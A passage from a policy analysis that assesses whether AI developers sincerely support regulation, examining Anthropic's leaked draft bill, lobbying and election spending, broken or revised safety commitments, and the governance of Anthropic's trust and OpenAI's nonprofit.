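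Other objections apply to both methods. Scoring can penalise openness, because a company that publishes its consultation responses gives researchers more to mark down than one that says nothing. The weights are also a matter of judgement. It may be unfair to blame a company for its trade association. Swenson found that associations sometimes fight reforms without strong support from their members, and a member may stay to change the association's position. The biggest problem is that private evidence is rare. The public learned what ExxonMobil's lobbyist thought of the carbon tax only because an undercover reporter recorded him.

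### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill, giving outsiders a rare look at an AI company's private requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress. It was 37 pages long and last edited on September 29, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The draft had no sponsor, an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties. It did not mention Anthropic, but the company soon confirmed that the text was its own.

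The draft would have put the Department of Commerce in charge of regulating frontier developers, using a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Developers would have had to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days. To stop a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could have suspended the model for an initial 45 days.

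Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, is a natural benchmark because the company said the draft put the framework into legislative language.

| Question | Framework (June) | Draft (September) |
|---|---|---|
| When can the government block a model? | The developer or its evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards, or the evaluation was missing or inadequate | The risk is foreseeable and imminent, and threatens over $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people |
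| Which dangers count? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen them | The first three |
| Who can block it? | An agency, either directly or only through a court | Only a court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who vets the evaluators? | Agencies could rate them and assign the best at random | They register with the department and certify themselves |
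| Who pays them? | Not settled; government money and a common fund are options | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| What happens to state laws? | They survive unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and preemption is narrow even then | The federal law overrides state rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

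Some of the draft is consistent with the framework. For example, Anthropic had publicly listed court enforcement as an option. But the draft usually takes the option that is easiest on developers, and in two places it is weaker than what Anthropic had publicly asked for.

One is the requirement that the danger be imminent. A model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon might be dangerous for months before any of them tried, and the government might be unable to prove imminence until it was too late. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that no publicly known AI accident would have met the draft's conditions.

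The other is preemption. Quartz (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state rules in return for a federal law weaker than the one Anthropic had set as its condition in June.

### The critics' case

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. The most detailed complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) is that Anthropic's version set no standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

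The draft's instructions to the court also favored the developer. The judge would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

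The department also could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance so quickly, but considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, containment failures and automated AI research.

The people making these complaints suspected that Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. According to Stanciuc, the draft would have barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. That would have made a repeat of what happened in June much less likely, and a self-serving company in Anthropic's position would have wanted such a clause.

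### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. At first, a spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then gave a fuller answer. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared a draft with a small number of congressional offices, though it did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. On blocking, he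 defended the use of courts but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

Cimino also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers unchanged. That seems to conflict with reports that the draft barred other agencies from suspending models, so an aide should check the wording of any revised version.

He had a weaker answer on the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which he said came directly from California law. California's SB 53 uses those numbers to define the risks that developers must assess and report, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could intervene. A high threshold protects a developer much more in the second case.

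Mowshowitz objected that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it would accept, even if it would like more. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He noted that the evaluator, whom the developer picks, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei answered Calvin in October and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He went further in a long post in early December, which 凤凰网 reproduces in full, in Chinese translation, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted and took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had made the draft look like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was not a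 serious attempt to get a law passed. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it.

He contrasted this with California's SB 1047 in 2024, when he spent hours a day for several weeks on the bill, drafted alternative versions and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Anthropic showed then that it can lobby in the open, because the letter became public at the time and anyone could compare the changes the company wanted with what it said about safety.

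Amodei also defended the use of courts on the merits. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion never has to develop a careful process and may approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This may well be right, but an agency would also have to justify itself if it blocked a model first and defended the decision in court afterward. And his argument is not a reason to instruct the judge to weigh only the harm of blocking.

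### How much the leak should count

Amodei's admission that he had not read the draft makes deliberate deception less likely. He had told his team to go ahead with it, but different people wrote the essays and the bill, and each may have meant what they wrote. Even so, the essays can mislead people who rely on them, because legislators negotiate with a company's lobbyists over text, and that text is the company's position. Amodei wrote in the same December post that Anthropic's advocacy in every setting matched what it had published, but the preemption clause did not, even if the mismatch was accidental.

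Anthropic's defenders can point out that the draft was far from what a self-serving company would want. It required evaluation, included some blocking power and, by Cimino's account, kept state liability law. Anthropic could have backed a bill that overrode state laws and gave nothing in return, the kind of preemption Amodei says the company spent much of 2025 and 2026 fighting. A sincere company might also open with modest terms because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger. Amodei says Anthropic took this approach to SB 53, after first working on a tougher draft.

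That defence is weaker because the FRONTIER Act already existed. A company that wants the strongest possible law does not usually offer legislators a weaker alternative to a bill with sponsors in both parties. If 25% of sincere developers and 50% of self-serving ones would have circulated such a draft in Anthropic's position, an aide who had put the probability of sincerity at 25% should lower it to about 14%.

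The promised revisions restore little of this, because Anthropic announced them after the leak. A stricter law is also more likely than it was in September, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Hacker and Pierson would point out that companies often start supporting a reform when a stricter law becomes more likely. Amodei said that Anthropic would support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to how well they fit his November proposals. Anthropic could make that promise easy to check by publishing each amendment on the day it asks for it.

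### OpenAI and the European AI Act

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a similar case, based on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act, arguing that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. A high-risk classification would have brought strict duties. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, though it gave their developers some separate obligations.

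TIME contrasted the paper with Altman's public calls for regulation. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because Altman wanted licences only for much more powerful future models, which is compatible with asking the EU to regulate GPT-3 lightly. An aide following the steps above would treat rules for existing and future models as separate questions, and would find little contradiction on either.

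The difference was in emphasis. OpenAI mostly told the public about the new agency, while it told officials in Brussels about the burden on GPT-3. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request. It could have published the paper at the same time, which would have made the eventual story much less damaging.

The episode also shows the value of Europe's rules on access to documents, which let TIME get OpenAI's paper by requesting it. No such request would have worked for Anthropic's draft, because it went to Congress.

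### What the companies spend on lobbying

AI developers have been spending much more on federal lobbying. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times, gives totals for the first half of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives a more recent figure for Meta.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Total | Average per quarter |
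|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | About $3.3 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | About $2.5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | $1.8 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | $1.1 million |

Anthropic's total nearly tripled from a year earlier, and OpenAI's nearly doubled. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further jump across the industry in the third quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew, so comparison with Meta's figure may make the other companies look slightly better than they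 should.

These totals are nearly useless as evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's $3.53 million paid for some mixture of fighting preemption, promoting its framework and looking after its ordinary business, and its filings don't show how much went to each. The sums are also tiny for such companies, which could easily afford to spend ten times as much on either policy or commercial goals.

Google, Meta and Microsoft lobby on many subjects besides AI, including privacy, taxes and competition law. A fair comparison would also count spending by the associations they pay for. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) did this for 11 technology companies and found that they and their associations spent a combined $20 million between January and March. The filings are more useful for finding out which bills a company lobbied on, so that a reporter can ask which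 changes it wanted.

### Money for elections

The companies and their leaders have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That total is over 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

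| Fund | Known donors | Reported sum | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm; Greg and Anna Brockman; the investor Joe Lonsdale; the AI search company Perplexity | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own count | A single national framework instead of separate state laws |
| Meta's committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $65 million for state races in 2026, according to The New York Times in February | State politicians who favour the AI industry |
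| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million, announced in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Meta's spending matches its public statements. The company has openly complained about a patchwork of state laws and refused to sign the European code of practice. It passes a test of consistency, which helps legislators know where it stands but isn't evidence that it supports regulation.

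OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Brockman, supports, first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. OpenAI has since endorsed an Illinois law that requires audits. Brockman helps run OpenAI, and the company would benefit from the fund's success, though he and his wife can spend their own money as they like and the company may not share his politics. An aide could ask OpenAI whether it wants Congress to override the Illinois law, and whether it will tell the fund its position.

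Anthropic's gift is moderate evidence of sincerity because it set the company against a well-funded opponent and an administration that was already hostile. By June, Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its exclusion from military supply chains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But the gift also served the company's interests. Anthropic already did most of what laws like SB 53 require, so it had little to lose from electing supporters of such laws. Without the gift, a fund financed by a competitor's president might have shaped Congress to suit that competitor.

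Public First Action is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, so Anthropic disclosed more than the law required when it announced its gift. This deserves only a little credit, since a company gets no goodwill from a donation nobody knows about. Disclosing the other donors is up to the group, but Anthropic could make it a condition of any further gift.

### What researchers can observe

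Lobbying and donations are only part of how companies influence policy. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems politicians pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying; ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research; and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

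These interviews show what informed people suspect, but not how often it happens. They also suggest that much of a company's influence leaves no document to score. If a conversation with an AI executive at a conference leads a legislator to think about bioweapons rather than jobs, a lobbying report won't show it.

Official consultations do leave documents, since anyone can comment when a federal agency proposes a rule, and most agencies post the comments online. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI consultations by ten federal agencies. They removed more than 10,000 attachments shorter than two pages, along with duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and to help classify them.

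The comments gave little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. All types of commenter cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

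Tran and colleagues claim only that comments alone are not a means of capture, which leaves open what companies do through other channels. A company that can get a meeting with a senior official has less need to fill its public comment with citations. The study also counted citations rather than recording positions, so it can't show whether any company asked an agency for weaker rules than it called for in public.

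A researcher could test this by using InfluenceMap's scale to score each developer's comments against its essays, and have a second person score a sample without knowing which company wrote each text. The comments include dates and names, and they often answer specific questions about the same rule, so companies are easy to compare.

Congressional offices could fill the largest gap themselves by announcing that they will publish any legislative text a company sends them, with the company's name and the date, perhaps after 30 days so that negotiations can begin in private. Some companies would then send less text or make their requests by phone. But a developer that meant what it said in public would lose little if its drafts were published under its name.

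## Sixth test: commitments that hold when they become expensive

Published lobbying drafts would show what a company wants this year, but a legislator also needs to know whether the company will still want it once it starts to harm the business. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later, the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share. OpenAI was praised when it made the promise and faced few consequences for breaking it.

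### An easy way out

Suppose a safety promise earns a company $30 million in goodwill. There is a 60% chance that keeping the promise will cost $5 million and a 40% chance that it will cost $100 million. A self-serving firm will keep its promise only if that costs less than breaking it. A sincere firm also values the protection itself, at $90 million in the expensive case.

| Cost of breaking the promise | Self-serving firm's payoff from promising | Sincere firm's payoff from promising | Result |
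|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +19 | +23 | Pools |
| 200 | −13 | +23 | Separates |

If breaking the promise costs 20, the self-serving firm makes the promise, collects the goodwill and backs out if keeping it becomes expensive. If breaking it costs 200, the firm would have to keep its word, so it doesn't promise. With these figures, the promise distinguishes the two firms once breaking it costs more than 67.5.

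The sincere firm does equally well in both rows because it never planned to back out. So when a company offers a promise, an aide can ask it to make the promise harder to break. A refusal is a bad sign unless the company can explain what it might learn that would justify a change.

A promise that is easy to break can still become good evidence of sincerity later. If keeping the promise turns out to cost 100 and breaking it would cost 20, a company that keeps it must value the protection at 80 or more.

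### What makes a promise hard to break

A company can tie its hands in several ways, and each has its own escape route:

| Device | Who can enforce it | How the company can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Public deadline | Anyone who notices and complains | Miss it and explain |
| Contract | The other party | Pay damages, or get the other party to agree to a change |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders, and sometimes state officials | Amend it |
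| Outside trustees | The trustees | Replace or overrule them, if the rules allow it |
| Law against false statements about the company's own safety policy | State officials, and sometimes investors | Change the policy first |

Deadlines are the weakest commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but took six.

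A charter can be nearly as weak if the people who benefit from changing it control the votes. xAI began as a benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it.

A contract works only if the other party cares about the promise. A customer who wants the newest model quickly would release a developer from its duty to test the model first.

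Laws against false statements make it riskier for a company to lie about a policy, but not to weaken it. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their safety frameworks. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. Such laws also depend on someone discovering the lie. Brundage suggests paying people anywhere in the world who report false claims about AI safety, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards whistleblowers who report fraud.

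### Promises in other industries

A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American chemical makers needed to win back public trust, and at the end of the decade their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental practices that every member had to adopt. The programme had no formal sanctions for members that fell short.

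King and Lenox tested its effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used toxic-release reports that about 3,600 chemical plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members then reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly.

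Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) returned to the question in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Membership was therefore a misleading sign of good conduct. A heavily polluting company had more to gain from the programme's reputation and could not lose that benefit by continuing to pollute. The association did not require outside certification until the 2000s.

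The EPA waives much of the fine for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were monitoring them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

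A second paper by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported their own violations went on to comply better than similar ones that did not. Regulators also inspected the self-reporting facilities less often, which could have made their record look better than it was, but their environmental performance improved too.

These studies suggest that an AI company's promise is more credible when somebody can check it, and that the company's record of keeping earlier promises is useful evidence. They also suggest that reporting its own failures counts in a company's favour, though a reduced fine gives self-serving firms a reason to report theirs too.

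### Sixteen companies and the White House

The largest check of AI companies' promises examined eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

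Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got a point for each indicator its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

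The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, so the score on securing model weights probably understates what companies were doing. The overall ranking also rewards companies that publish a lot.

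The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company gets the same point for a practice it adopted years earlier. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to fulfil it and what they would have done anyway. OpenAI's 83.3% is evidence that the company documents its safety work well. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a loss to keep a promise, because a leading developer could meet most of the indicators without giving up much.

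The wording also left a loophole. For the first seven signatories, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals might have had no obligations.

### How the developers rewrote their safety policies

The leading developers' safety policies contained promises that would cost more to keep. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, allowed the release only of models whose risks OpenAI rated medium or lower after adding safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set capability levels that would call for extra protection, and set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective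 computing power.

All three companies have since revised their policies several times. The main changes were:

| Date | Company | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six | To avoid rushed, poor-quality tests |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Said that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones | Precautions protect the public fully only if the whole industry takes them |
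| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Other policies suited persuasion better, and a rival's release could change the overall risk |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some internal uses of models | New research on these risks |
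| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, and added regular public risk reports | Stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace |

OpenAI attached conditions to its escape clause, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. Before using the clause, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

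By 2026 all three companies had made their most expensive promises depend, at least partly, on what competitors did. Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so last, but its change was also the largest, because its original promise to stop was the clearest.

Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who criticised Anthropic's draft bill, included the February revision in a list of the company's retreats, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin also complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. SB 53 holds a company to the framework it publishes under the law, so if that is the weaker document, Anthropic could fall short of its better-known policy without necessarily breaching its legal framework. An aide who hears a company cite its safety policy should ask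 whether that policy is the document enforceable under the law.

### Correction or retreat

The companies have a reasonable defence. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure whether a model could help build a biological weapon, or what a model would look like three years later. A company that stuck to every rule it wrote then would waste effort on bad tests and might neglect dangers it had not foreseen. Amodei told Calvin that the changes to Anthropic's policy and the separate framework gave the company flexibility it needed.

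Timing is the best clue to whether a company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden. A company that changes a rule long before it affects any product gains little from the change, so it is probably trying to improve the rule. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the weights. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Stopping a trusted employee is much harder than stopping an outside thief, and the old requirement may have been unrealistic, but a company has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion a week before a launch.

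An aide should also look at what replaced the old rule. A company that swaps one test for biological risk for a better one that costs as much has probably made a correction, but a company that replaces the test with a page about its values has weakened its commitment.

The direction of the changes can help show whether they are honest corrections, if there are enough of them. If honest corrections were as likely to tighten a policy as to loosen it, five changes would all loosen it by chance once in 32 times. This calculation overstates the case against a company whose first policy was unusually strict, because honest corrections to an overcautious rule would mostly loosen it. Google's 2025 revisions included both tightening and loosening.

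Anthropic's change in February 2026 looks more like a retreat than a correction. The company said that a single developer might be unable to achieve some of the protections its old policy would have required for more capable models. That may be true, but Anthropic had promised in the old policy to stop in that case, and it removed the promise as keeping it was becoming expensive.

The replacement still allowed outside scrutiny, and METR twice found fault with the new risk reports. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic postponed its next training run on its own, though for weeks rather than for as long as safety might require. That delay is better evidence of sincerity than the 2023 promise, because by then Anthropic's own rules allowed it to continue.

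### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

A company can also give outsiders power over its future decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty, not the public that the company is supposed to benefit. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least $2 million of shares or 2% of the total, whichever is less.

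Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no shares in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the preliminary prospectus for Anthropic's share sale (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, puts that majority at four of seven directors, one of whom needs an additional approval.

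The other three seats depend on a general shareholder vote. In November's listing, the seven founders received a single share that carries 50.1% of that vote, and members of the public who bought shares split the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, normally have no vote. The Trust's share never expires, but Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

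Outside investors therefore can't use their votes to force Anthropic to drop a safety policy. That makes its promises somewhat more credible, since pressure from shareholders is one of the main reasons a listed company might break such promises. But the founders also benefit, because they keep control no matter how many of their shares they give away.

The Trust is a weaker check on the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Before the listing, a large majority of stockholders could end the Trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic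 IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, so an aide can now look up the exact votes required.

The Trust also works only through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it and then replace directors who ignored them.

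The Trust has used its power to elect directors, but not always promptly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, lists three directors the Trust had chosen by early October: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. By leaving the seat empty, the Trust had gone five months without the majority it could elect. Its choices had filled all four seats for only a few weeks, between Narasimhan's arrival in April and Kreps's resignation.

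The trustees could also be more independent of management. Existing trustees, rather than the company, choose new ones. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company. Still, a trustee who might want a senior job there has a reason not to annoy its executives, and Anthropic could remove that reason by refusing to hire trustees for some years after they leave the trust.

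The four remaining trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic's contracts, by contrast, are a tied-hands commitment to growth. Zinner reports that the company has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, so Anthropic could survive a pause of some months. A pause of a year or two would be far harder, because the company would still owe these payments but wouldn't have the new models that were supposed to fund them.

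The company has also put about 5% of its shares, worth some $75 billion at the November 20 price, into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable giving. That is a large sacrifice for shareholders, but it is little evidence of support for regulation, since a company could give away billions and still fight safety laws.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's structure gives its guardians stronger powers on paper. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the business since the October 2025 restructuring. The Foundation can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block anything the business does related to safety and security. On those matters, the directors must ignore investors' interests.

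| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders' share decides the rest | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Can the guardians block a release directly? | No, only through the directors they elect | Yes, through the safety committee |
| Do the guardians also run the business? | Trustees and directors are separate bodies | All but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
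| Who can overrule the guardians? | The founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | Investors can't |

The overlap between the two OpenAI boards weakens the veto. A director who has approved a launch for the business is unlikely to then block it for the Foundation. Fried told Fortune that Altman had selected the current board (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). OpenAI has not announced any case in which the committee used its veto against management.

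OpenAI's earlier board did use its power when it fired Altman in November 2023. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a legal right to overrule the board, but the board would have had very little left to govern if the staff had gone. Anthropic's trustees would face the same danger if they removed a popular chief executive, and Anthropic's employees now also have a formal vote on some matters.

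Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts, lawsuits and billions of dollars in lost market value, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter therefore preferred Anthropic's pre-listing design, because investors' power to end the Trust would discourage trustees from going too far.

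That is good advice for investors, but the same feature makes the Trust less useful as a commitment. Trustees who can lose their positions for doing something expensive will probably avoid doing it, even though that is when outsiders most need them to act. Fried acknowledged in June that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet been tested. The listing has since changed who could overrule the trustees, but it has not shown how they would behave under pressure.

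OpenAI had already changed its promises about profit. Its 2025 restructuring removed the profit caps that Altman had cited to the Senate and introduced ordinary shares instead. OpenAI said it needed a simpler structure to raise the enormous sums its work required. It had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states.

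Only the part of the commitment that public officials could enforce survived, and even that may not be permanent. Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if it had trouble selling shares to the public at a good price. An aide could ask OpenAI now to promise both attorneys general in writing that it won't make such a request.

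## Combining the tests into a judgement on each AI developer

Most developers have a mixed record on the six tests. In the same year, for example, OpenAI endorsed a law requiring outside audits and testified for a bill that would have shielded it from liability. An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine such acts into one estimate of the probability that a company's support is sincere, as long as they don't count the same evidence twice.

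### When a second act adds little

In the earlier example, an aide gave a company a 25% chance of being sincere, then raised it to 57% after a costly step that sincere firms were four times as likely to take. Suppose the company takes another step, which 60% of sincere firms and 20% of self-serving ones would take. If the steps are independent, meaning that a firm of either type is no likelier to take the second because it took the first, the aide can multiply the likelihood ratios:

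1/3 × 4 × 3 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%.

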